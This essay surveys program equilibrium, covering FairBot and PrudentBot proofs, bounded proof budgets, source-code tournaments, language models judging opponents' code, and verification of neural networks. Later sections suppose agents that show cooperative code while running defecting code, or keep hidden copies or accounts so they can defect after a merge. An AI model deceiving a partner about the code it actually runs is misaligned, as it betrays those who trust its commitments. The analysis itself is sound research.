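| PrudentBot_k | D, D | C, C |
| FairBot_k | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |

Nobody knows which column is right for the first four opponents. If the proofs are too long, PrudentBot_k defects against all fourteen programs in the full version of this table, as DefectBot would. If they are short enough, it cooperates with FairBot_k, CIMCIC and a copy of itself, as a PrudentBot should. It would then do worse against CUPOD, because CUPOD could prove that PrudentBot_k defects and would defect in return.

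Duclaux and colleagues list Open Problem 9 as answered because the program exists and they have worked out its row. This is correct for the question as Critch and colleagues phrased it. But anyone can write down a PrudentBot with a length limit, and the more interesting question is whether such a program can cooperate with FairBot_k and with itself.

### A second, larger budget

One possible remedy is to give the DefectBot test a budget K much larger than k, while keeping the cooperation test's budget at k. The argument below is an original sketch, not a published theorem, and no proof checker has verified it.

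Let d be the sentence "FairBot_k defects against DefectBot". We want to show that d always has a proof of at most K symbols, and that S itself can prove this.

1. FairBot_k's search against DefectBot either succeeds or fails.
2. If it succeeds, S has a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. S also has a short proof, from DefectBot's code, that DefectBot defects. Together they give a contradiction, from which S can derive any sentence, including d, in a few more lines.
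3. If it fails, S can go through every text of up to k symbols, show that none is the required proof, and conclude d. With an alphabet of *a* symbols there are fewer than a^(k+1) such texts, and each one takes relatively little space to check. The whole proof therefore fits within K = a^(2k) symbols when k is large.
4. In both cases, d has a proof of at most K symbols.

If S is consistent, the case in line 2 never occurs. S cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule this case out, but d has a proof in this case too. S can therefore carry out the whole argument and prove, for all large k, that FairBot_k passes the DefectBot test.

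Only the cooperation test remains, and the bounded Löb theorem gives mutual cooperation for large k, as it does for two FairBots.

Two PrudentBots of this kind also cooperate. Each must prove that the other defects against DefectBot, which follows if the other's *cooperation* test fails. That test has the smaller budget k, so the same two cases apply and K is again large enough. If the proof also had to cover a failed search of length K, it would need a third budget exponential in K, which would in turn require a fourth, and so on.

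The second budget therefore seems to remove the logical obstacle, but it is useless in practice. Someone could write down the proof that two FairBots cooperate and supply it to the program, but not the proof in line 3, which has to deal with every text that a brute-force search would try. K also has to be exponential in the *opponent's* budget, which the designer may not know in advance.

A polynomial budget might be enough, since Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length, but the argument also needs S to prove in general that these proofs exist. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák, 2020) describes proofs of this kind that a computer can construct in polynomial time and a weak theory can verify. However, the paper considers theories that add finitely many axioms to a weak base theory, so its result does not apply directly to PA.

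### A stronger theory for the second test

The unbounded PrudentBot solves its version of this problem by using PA+1 for the DefectBot test. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This is true of their programs, which all search the same system S, but a designer could write a PrudentBot that searches PA for the first test and PA+1 for the second, with a budget of k symbols for each. The following sketch is again original.

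PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so one fixed proof in PA+1 shows that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so the whole proof fits within k symbols when k is large. PA can prove that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot_k passes the DefectBot test. The bounded Löb theorem then gives mutual cooperation as before. The same reasoning works for two PrudentBots.

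This looks like the better remedy. The proof is short enough for someone to supply, and it also covers FairBots with other budgets, as long as the budget k is large enough to fit the opponent's number. The remedy adds only the axiom that PA is consistent. Anyone who relies on FairBot_k's proofs already accepts this axiom, because they trust PA to be sound, and a sound theory is consistent.

If either sketch is right, a bounded PrudentBot can have all four properties of the original for large enough k. Open Problem 9 doesn't require the bot to use a single budget or proof system, and Critch and colleagues thought existing methods might be enough to design such a bot. The table's undecided outcomes would remain so, because they concern one particular design.

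Both remedies have problems when the opponent is a FairBot that searches PA+1. With the larger budget, the step from a contradiction to d fails because a contradiction in PA+1 does not let PA prove every sentence. A merely polynomial increase in the budget probably wouldn't help either. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that theories like PA have no polynomial-length proofs that PA+1, or its counterpart for another theory, is free of contradictions up to length n. Using PA+1 in the DefectBot test brings back the bounded consistency problem, now for PA+1. The designer can use PA+2 for this test instead, as in the unbounded case, but an opponent that searches PA+2 would then cause the same problem.

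## Experiments with open programs and language models

The match outcomes so far come from theorems about the programs, and almost nobody has run the proof searches. But programmers have held tournaments for programs with open code, and researchers have recently had language models read an opponent's code.

### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of this subject. Entrants wrote programs in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to run another. Each program received its opponent's source code and played every other program once. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran its opponent against one particular program that always cooperates. The entry cooperated if the opponent cooperated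 in that run.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes a tournament with 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two entrants got 38 and 36. All three of their programs ignored the opponent's code and chose a move at random, with Sy's weighted towards defection.

Luck played a large part because each pair met only once. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader later ran the tournament another 100 times, and these three averaged about 26 each. Sy's average was 34.95, behind the programs by Quinn (37.08) and selbram (36.15).

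Those two programs examined their opponents, but neither did well by establishing that an opponent would cooperate in return. Quinn's program cooperated with programs it recognised as CooperateBots. Against all others it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that opponents that tried to simulate it might run out of time and lose a point. Selbram's program simulated its opponents and was meant to cooperate with those that also simulated it, but it defected in every match of the official run. A commenter found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a program that always defects.

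The 2014 tournament had different rules. A match lasted 100 rounds, each program played all the others, and the weakest dropped out, as the organiser explained in the comments on *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. Programs could run their opponents but could not read their code. Eleven programs took part, and the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. In 963 of them, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other throughout and tied. All three simulated the opponent to check whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

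Even here, simulation may not have mattered much. DavidMonRoBot, one of the two joint winners, played tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's previous move) except against opponents that didn't simulate it. There were only three such opponents, and the bot's author thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well. Players could also punish each other over the 100 rounds of a match, so the tournament provides little evidence about cooperation in a game played once.

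### Simulation with a random stopping rule

Two programs that simulate each other never stop unless they sometimes skip the simulation. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed GroundedFairBot as an alternative to proof search that needs less computation. It cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code with its own code as the input and copies the resulting move.

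When two GroundedFairBots meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends after 1/ε programs on average. For ε = 0.05 that is 20 programs, which is far less work than a brute-force search for proofs. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

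This pair is also a program equilibrium if ε is below ½. With the payoffs used so far, a player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y gets 1 − x + 2y on average. Suppose one designer switches to a program that cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability c. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the designer who switched gets

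1 − c + 2(ε + (1 − ε)c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This is highest when c = 1, where it equals 2, so switching never pays.

GroundedFairBot saves computation but can be exploited, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. For ε = 0.05, DefectBot averages 1.1 points against it and GroundedFairBot averages 0.95. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

A simulation also establishes less than a proof if the opponent acts at random. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of what the simulated program does. This is right for a deterministic opponent, because the simulated move is the one it will make in the match. An opponent that chooses at random chooses again in the match, so its move may differ from the one GroundedFairBot simulated.

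With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. If ε is below ½, the number of simulations tends to grow from one level to the next, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared source of randomness, so that all simulations at the same depth read the same random number and stop together.

### Language models that write replies to code

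A language model can read a program and judge what it does without running it or proving anything about it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the first study of language models as readers of code in games where every agent can see the others' source code. That study, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, tested how models play such games and relied mainly on the reasoning the models could already do when prompted.

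Lin and colleagues add a training loop in which OpenAI's o4-mini model receives the source code of the opponent's program and writes a program to play against it. After the two programs play, the model receives any error messages and a record of the moves and rewards, then revises its program. After several revisions, the players swap roles, and the model writes a new program for the other side.

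The model therefore reads the code, predicts what will do well against it, and uses test matches to correct its mistakes. No step proves anything about the opponent. The results measure the programs' rewards, not how often the model misread the code.

In three small games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In one of these, the Climbing Game, each player receives 11 if both choose their first action but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs immediately reached the maximum combined reward of 22 in this game. They were less reliable in a game where two agents move around a grid and must pick up each item of food together. Some runs came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later stages. At some steps the model's program contained errors and didn't run.

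In all of these games both players want the same outcome, so neither has a reason to defect. The method would probably struggle in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the model can read the opponent's code but the program it writes can't. The best reply to a program that can't read its opponent's code is to defect, so each round of revision would push both sides towards defection. FairBot avoids this because its condition for cooperating is part of the program that plays.

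### Strategies written in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player submits a short document describing a strategy in ordinary English instead of a program. In each round one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with the other or takes everything. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's document implies.

A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Every pair of strategies plays twice, with each as dictator once. One strategy's total payoff from the two rounds is as follows.

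| | Other strategy shares | Other strategy takes |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| It takes | 7.55 | 4.11 |

The two rounds together form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which sharing is cooperation. A dictator who shares gives up 0.68, and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much.

The main tournament had nine strategies, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the decision for all 81 combinations of dictator and recipient, including each strategy against itself. The counts in the table are out of nine.

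| Strategy | Shares with | Times it shares | Times others share with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | strategies that would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperative strategies that are not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | strategies that would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
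| Anti-exploiter | strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | strategies that would share with their own copies | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | strategies whose choice depends on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Mirror uses FairBot's rule but doesn't require a proof. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule, and no counterpart of Löb's theorem determines which it does. The language model chose to share here, which Glass attributes to the model rather than the strategy. Another model could read the strategy correctly and still take.

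To find out how much the results depend on the judge, Glass gave the same documents to two other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 of the 81 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in 78. In eight of Fable's cases, a safety filter blocked the request and another Claude model decided instead. The disagreements were about how to apply vague wording, such as whether a strategy counts as too generous.

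Models that agree could all be making the same mistake, but the published decisions allow a partial check of accuracy. The rules for Mirror, Chivalry and Universalizability refer only to what other strategies would do, so we can compare their decisions with the rest of the results. All 27 are consistent. A rule like "share with strategies that seem kind" has no independent answer to compare with, so it is unclear what an error rate would mean.

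Cooperation coalition and Chivalry represent opposite sides of the dispute over whether to exploit CooperateBot. The coalition takes from Generous, as PrudentBot would, because Generous rewards strategies that take from everyone. Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous, including the coalition. Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies become more common, starting from 2,000 random mixtures and with strong selection. In 79.6% of cases, the population ended up with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous almost disappeared. In the other 20.4%, Chivalry survived, and so did Generous, at about 17% of the population. The outcome depended mostly on how common the coalition and Chivalry each were at the start.

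### Programs that receive only a belief

A reader of someone else's code or strategy may reach a probable judgement instead of a proof. Duclaux and colleagues study programs in this position. Both designers choose from the same finite set of programs, but each program receives a *belief* instead of its opponent's code. A belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be.

A *transparency map* τ determines the belief each program receives about the opponent's program. If the opponent submits program q, the first player's program receives the belief τ₁(q). At one extreme, τ₁(q) assigns probability 1 to q, which is the same as seeing the code. At the other, τ₁(q) is the same for every q, so it gives no information about the opponent's program.

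Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot_k and other programs to this setting with a *caution level* α between 0 and 1. The adapted program determines which possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of their identity. It cooperates if the probabilities it assigns to those opponents add up to at least α.

The adapted FairBot_k can be exploited because the actual opponent may differ from the possible opponent programs its proofs are about. The proofs themselves are as sound as before.

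### If nobody can detect a deviation

Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of information about an opponent make no difference to whether programs can cooperate. Their theorem concerns a designer who can change what their program does without changing what the other side sees.

The first designer has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program p they might submit, every belief μ that their program might receive, and every move x, there is another program r such that

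1. τ₂(r) = τ₂(p), so the other side receives the same belief about r as about p
2. r plays x when it receives μ.

The definition for the second designer is the same with the roles reversed. If both designers have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. (This holds for equilibria in which nobody randomises.)

The proof of the first half assumes that (p, q) is a program equilibrium in which p plays a and q plays b.

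1. Let μ = τ₁(q) be the belief that p receives, and let x be the first player's best reply to b in the original game.
2. By assumption, there is a program r that plays x on μ and looks the same as p to the other side.
3. If the first designer submits r instead of p, then q receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b. The first designer gets the payoff of x against b.
4. In an equilibrium this switch can't be an improvement, so a must do at least as well against b as x does. But x is a best reply, so a is one too.
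5. The same argument for the second designer shows that b is a best reply to a. The moves (a, b) are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

For the other half, let (a, b) be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Suppose the first designer submits a program that always plays a, and the second submits one that always plays b. If the first designer switches to any other program, the second program still plays b, so the first designer can't do better than by playing a. The same is true for the second designer.

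In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome left. This holds even if only one designer has undetectable deviations. Steps 1 to 4 show that this designer's program defects in every equilibrium. The other designer would then submit DefectBot rather than a program that cooperates with a defector. Being able to read one side's code perfectly therefore doesn't sustain cooperation if the other side can hide what its program will do.

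The condition requires every program to have at least one double that looks the same to the other side and makes the opposite move. It fails if programs can see each other's code, and holds if they see nothing. It can also hold if they see something irrelevant to the game, such as which company made the opponent, provided that each company has some programs that make each move. Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example of a partial view. An observer who sees only how a program behaves on a list of test inputs can't detect a change in its behavior on any other input.

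### A sharp threshold for cooperation

Between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a particular set of eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot_k and CUPOD. The others simulate the opponent against simpler programs:

- TitForTatBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot.
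- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates with most opponents that show some willingness to cooperate.

The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The outcomes of FairBot_k's matches against DBot and EBot depend on the bounded consistency problem. The main results assume that the necessary proofs are too long, so FairBot_k defects in both matches and its opponent cooperates.

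If the programs can see each other's code, there are equilibria with full cooperation, full defection, and mutual cooperation 11/18 of the time. Both players use FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, usually with a mixture of FairBot_k, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

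The experiments reduced transparency by making the beliefs less precise. A belief gives the most weight to the actual opponent and to programs similar to it. Similarity is measured either by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs make different moves, or by syntax, counting the changes needed to turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level t is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so at t = 0.48 the signal removes about 1.4 bits on average.

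With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, both players defect in every equilibrium when the transparency level t is 0.47. At 0.48, the next level tested, Duclaux and colleagues find an equilibrium with full cooperation, and all their simulated populations end up cooperating fully. The table shows the lowest transparency level, tested in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

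| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency. At a caution level of 1 they need complete transparency, because any less precise belief assigns some probability to every program, including DefectBot.

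Some of the sharpness comes from the design. A program's move depends only on whether a probability is above or below α, so gradual changes in the beliefs produce sudden changes in the moves. With only eight programs, a few such changes can create a new equilibrium. The value 0.48 is therefore specific to this set of programs, measure of similarity and payoffs. No language models were tested, and there is no reason to expect the same value for them.

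Partial cooperation also occurs in a few narrow ranges below the threshold. At a caution level of 0.8 and transparency levels from 0.13 to 0.15, the simulated populations never settle, and mutual cooperation occurs about a fifth of the time.

The single threshold also depends on the assumption about the two undecided matches. If the necessary proofs are short enough, FairBot_k cooperates with DBot and EBot. In that case, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as it rises further.

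## What a proof of cooperation states and what it assumes

When FairBot cooperates with an opponent, it has found a proof of the sentence Opp(Me) = C, where Opp is the opponent's program and Me is FairBot. The sentence concerns one program, one input and one action.

Opp is a text, not the person or company that submitted it. Me is a text too, so a proof that Opp cooperates with a FairBot whose budget is 1,000 symbols doesn't cover a FairBot whose budget is 1,001. (Modal opponents are an exception for rewritten programs, since they treat two programs alike if PA proves that both always make the same moves.)

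C is only a label. Nothing in arithmetic connects it with keeping an agreement or giving up a point.

Neither the sentence being proved nor FairBot's code contains payoffs. FairBot has no utility function, which is a function that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. Suppose we change the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Two FairBots still cooperate, because the proof that they do uses only their code, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

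The sentence also leaves out why the opponent cooperates, though the attached proof may contain a clue. A proof that CooperateBot cooperates need only use the line that outputs C, while the usual proof for two FairBots relies on each one's rule about the other. But a sentence can have many proofs, and FairBot accepts any of them, so we have to study an opponent's code to find out why it cooperates.

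### Two examples

PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, but PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Suppose a firm submits FairBot against PrudentBot, gets 2 points and concludes that PrudentBot is a cooperative program. For a second, separate game, the firm replaces FairBot with CooperateBot, because FairBot cooperated in the first game and CooperateBot takes less computation. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and the firm gets 0 points.

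The firm's program made the same move in both games, but PrudentBot's move depends on the program it receives as well as on that program's move. The original proof is still correct, but the firm mistakenly applied it to a different input.

The second example concerns the programs' *principals*, the people or organisations they act for. One campaign wants a city to build an airport, and another wants to stop it. Each must decide whether to run attack adverts in the final week. If both do, the adverts cancel out and both campaigns waste money, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which holding back is cooperation. Both submit identical FairBot code.

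Each program proves FB(FB) = C. Both search in the same order, so they find the same proof and produce identical certificates. Someone who received a certificate without a name attached couldn't tell whether it came from the campaign for the airport or the one against it. Reading the full source code wouldn't help, because neither campaign put its aims into the code. Choosing FairBot over DefectBot may be some evidence about a campaign, but it doesn't distinguish these two, because both made that choice.

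### If the proof system is unsound

The argument that FairBot is unexploitable assumes that PA is sound. If all the programs halt, it is enough for PA to be consistent. If Opp halts and defects against FairBot_k, PA can prove that it defects, because a proof can list every step of Opp's run. PA therefore cannot also prove that Opp cooperates unless it is inconsistent.

This explains why the FairBot with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" could be exploited. Its proof system was consistent, but its opponent's move depended on whether PA is consistent, which no finished run can settle. If the proof system were inconsistent, even DefectBot could exploit a FairBot_k that had a large enough budget.

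Few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, so a bug in the proof checker is a more likely problem. Critch and colleagues assume a checker that accepts only valid proofs. If the checker accepts some faulty ones, an opponent could exploit the bug by supplying a faulty proof that it will cooperate, then defecting.

Bugs of this kind are a practical concern for people who build verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest between tools that prove properties of neural networks. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. One set of problems encoded 100 logical formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not. The organisers knew in advance which formulas were satisfiable, so they could catch a tool that claimed to have proved something false.

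### If the displayed code is not the code that runs

Barasz and colleagues call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most notable artificial feature of their setup. Suppose one designer displays FairBot but runs DefectBot. The other designer's FairBot correctly proves that the displayed program would cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0, while DefectBot gets 3.

A designer who can always do this has undetectable deviations in the sense of Duclaux and colleagues, because the other side's information depends only on the displayed code. Their theorem then implies that mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

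No proof in PA can rule out such a switch. A commenter on the forum question *How could AIs see each other's source code?* points out that what code a machine is running is an empirical question. An AI would have to answer it by observation, for example by attaching a debugger to the other machine's processor and copying its memory.

With *hardware attestation*, the processor itself provides the evidence:

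1. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When a program loads into a protected area of memory, the chip computes a fingerprint of its code. This is a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had altered the code.
3. The other side sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint. The random number shows that the signature is new.
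4. The other side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects from the displayed code.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with some version of this feature. The evidence is reliable only if the manufacturer is trustworthy and the key stays secret, since anyone who extracted the key could sign FairBot's fingerprint while running DefectBot. The fingerprint is of the machine code, so someone also has to check that that code does the same thing as the source code FairBot reasons about.

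A *cryptographic proof of execution* shows that a program with a particular fingerprint, given a particular input, produced the output C. The owner publishes the program's fingerprint, runs the program and computes a short proof, which anyone can check quickly without rerunning the program. The method doesn't require a trusted chip, but it assumes that certain computational problems are too hard for a cheat to solve. Producing the proof usually takes far more work than running the program.

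An execution proof can't replace the proof that FairBot looks for, because an execution proof exists only once the program has finished. If two programs each waited for the other's execution proof, neither would ever move, just as when two programs simulate each other. Designers could use both kinds of proof, a PA proof to choose the move and an execution proof to show afterwards that the displayed program made it.

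Critch and colleagues argue that ordinary game theory also requires players to be partly transparent. Players who reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game must have some way of knowing what the others will do, and they could often use that same method to reveal their programs instead. But no player in a Nash equilibrium gains by secretly changing their move, whereas a player who has shown FairBot to another FairBot gains a point by secretly running DefectBot. Evidence about code therefore has to be reliable even when players have a reason to fake it.

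### If the code changes or doesn't control the act

Attestation shows what was in the machine's memory when the chip signed. The owner could attest FairBot and load DefectBot five minutes later. An agent that can rewrite its own code raises the same problem. Critch and colleagues see this ability as an opportunity, since such an agent could adopt a rule like FairBot's and then reveal the change. But the agent might also be able to change back.

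Even if the right program runs, it only outputs a symbol, which someone or something must then act on. The two charitable funds, for example, can each spend $10,000 on the climate or on their own streets. Suppose one fund's program outputs C, but the employee responsible for the payment spends the money on street cleaning. The other fund then gets 20,000 units of value instead of 40,000, even though its proof about the program was correct.

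One way to deal with both problems is to give the program sole control of the money. The program could authorise payments with a key that it creates inside the protected memory, where nothing else can read it. If the owner then loaded a different program, that program couldn't spend the money.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a more radical solution in which two AIs that want to cooperate build a third AI together to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. They then transfer all their information and physical assets to it, which leaves them with no means to defect. Each AI only needs to verify the new one during its construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

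A simple version of this works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a workshop that both players trust builds a machine from a program they agree on, and each player can hand over its move to the machine. If both do, the machine cooperates for both, and each gets 2. If only one does, the machine defects for that player, and the other gets at most 1.

Merging this way requires a trusted workshop and a way to check that the transfer is complete. Otherwise, an AI with a hidden copy or a secret account could merge and still defect. Dai noticed a related difficulty for minds that can't merge but can modify themselves to share a goal. They may need a trusted third party to verify the changes, and none exists when only two groups are left.

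Dai's successor also has to pass a more demanding test than FairBot's opponents, because the two AIs have to verify what the successor will try to achieve in general, rather than one move in one game.

### If the formal game leaves something out

Critch and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move called encroachment. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −2. If the programs can output only these three moves, a proof that the opponent cooperates also rules out encroachment.

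But suppose the designers wrote their FairBots for the ordinary game, and one principal can encroach by other means, perhaps with a second program that nobody has displayed. Each FairBot correctly proves that the other cooperates, and the honest player still gets −2, which is worse than any payoff in the game the designers had in mind.

The formal game can also leave out people affected by the outcome. If two sellers' programs "cooperate" by keeping prices high, both sellers get the payoffs they expected, but their customers pay more. A proof that the programs cooperate doesn't show that people outside the game should want them to.

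### Formal proofs about neural networks

FairBot is only a few lines long, but many of today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans, for example by merging their utility functions. A reply, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, doubts that AIs will have explicit utility functions. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans looking at each other's MRI scans, and concludes that this would require much better methods for interpreting networks.

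Researchers can already prove some properties of networks. The table gives examples from Ladner and colleagues and, in the last row, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | its turn advice meets set conditions for a range of aircraft states |
| Sentence classifier | one hidden layer of 128 units | it gives the right label throughout a region that contains rewordings of a sentence |
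| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | the label stays the same if pixel values change by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | the label stays the same if some or all of the pixels change slightly |
| LipNeXt image classifier | 2 billion parameters | the label stays the same within a set distance of the image |

The first four rows are tasks for the contest's tools, which don't always succeed. In tests on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, a leading tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each. Large language models are also transformers, but the contest's transformers are tiny because transformers are hard to verify. The sentence classifier's input is a list of numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

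LipNeXt can be much larger because its design makes proofs easy. No layer can increase the difference between two inputs, so a small change to an image can only change the label scores slightly, which isn't enough to overturn a top label that is far enough ahead. Hu and colleagues report that their largest model is guaranteed to give the right label for 22.4% of ImageNet images at a distance of 1. A version trained for a distance of 36/255 reaches 41.2%. The design excludes attention, a central component of language models, because there is no simple way to limit how much it amplifies changes.

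These guarantees are of little use to FairBot. They show that similar inputs get the same output, but two programs with nearly identical texts can behave in opposite ways, so an agent that has to tell FairBot from DefectBot should sometimes change its move because of a single character.

*BEAVER* (2025) comes closer to what FairBot needs. It computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt has a certain property. The prompt could contain FairBot's code, and the property could be that the response chooses C. A guarantee that this probability is at least 0.9 is the kind of statement the probabilistic version of FairBot tries to prove. With the same computing budget, BEAVER's method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling.

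The method computes its bounds by exploring the model's possible responses, so two models that each had to verify the other before responding would never finish, like two programs that simulate each other. *BEAVER* acknowledges that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible at their current scale.

Rounding can also mean that a property proved of a network may not hold when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification tools assume a network calculates with exact real numbers, while computers round their results. If two outputs are almost equal, rounding can change which one is larger.

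*Guaranteed-safe AI*, which aims to build AI systems with proofs that they meet safety requirements, offers a possible way around these limits. *Provably safe systems* (2023), an early statement of this approach, points out that language models can already write code and prove theorems. People could have a large network write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets a specification, instead of proving something about the network itself. They would then have to trust only the proof checker and the specification.

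The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that when people supplied the code and AI systems only had to prove that it met its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the systems had to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded in 27% of cases in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny.

This approach suits proof-based cooperation because "outputs C against FairBot" is easy to specify, whereas nobody has a complete specification of "safe". An AI agent could write a short program to play on its behalf, much like the spouses who hire lawyers, and FairBot would only need to prove that this program cooperates. But the proof would cover only the program, and the agent might still find another way to defect.

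### The cooperative affidavit

In what Critch and colleagues call a "cooperative affidavit", two institutions inspect each other and then sign a prediction that they will cooperate. It is a looser form of FairBot's certificate and depends on looser versions of the same assumptions. The inspectors' judgement replaces the proof system, and the inspection records replace the source code. Those records may describe staff who were on their best behaviour. After the signing, people can leave, boards can change the policies, and those who stay may not follow them.

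The affidavit also never defines what counts as cooperation. It states only that the institutions "are going to cooperate", so each could believe it had cooperated while accusing the other of defecting. Opp(Me) = C at least refers to a specific output.

But an inspection can reveal more than one future act. Someone who has read a company's policies and interviewed its staff will have some idea of how it behaves in its other dealings, though not a certain one.

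Barasz and colleagues think governments and corporations may resemble the agents in their paper more closely than individual people do, but warn that applying the theorems to them would not be straightforward. For Critch and colleagues' theorems to apply, a reasoner must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive new beliefs from old ones, and refer to these derivations and the resources needed to produce them. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but it is unclear whether an organisation's collective decisions count as reasoning of this kind.

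It would also be hard to tell whether an affidavit had worked. Critch and colleagues cite research on currency crises as evidence that predictions can make themselves come true. They also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who warned that it is very hard to distinguish self-fulfilling crises from those that would have happened anyway. Similarly, if two institutions sign an affidavit and then cooperate, they might have done so without it.

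## Extending the proof to other games

PrudentBot's certificate covers the match it is playing and a hypothetical match between its opponent and DefectBot. A designer could add sentences about the opponent's moves against other programs, with other payoffs, or in different games. The certificate would then describe more of the opponent's conduct, but still nothing else about the opponent.

### Matching pennies

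*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to any game with finitely many players and moves. An agent has one formula for each of its moves, and exactly one of these formulas is true in any match.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match and Player 2 wins if they differ. Each player wants to be unpredictable, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. A modal agent can't randomize because it always makes the same move against a given opponent. Mennen proves that when designers submit modal agents to play for them, the game between the designers has no equilibrium, even if they pick their agents at random.

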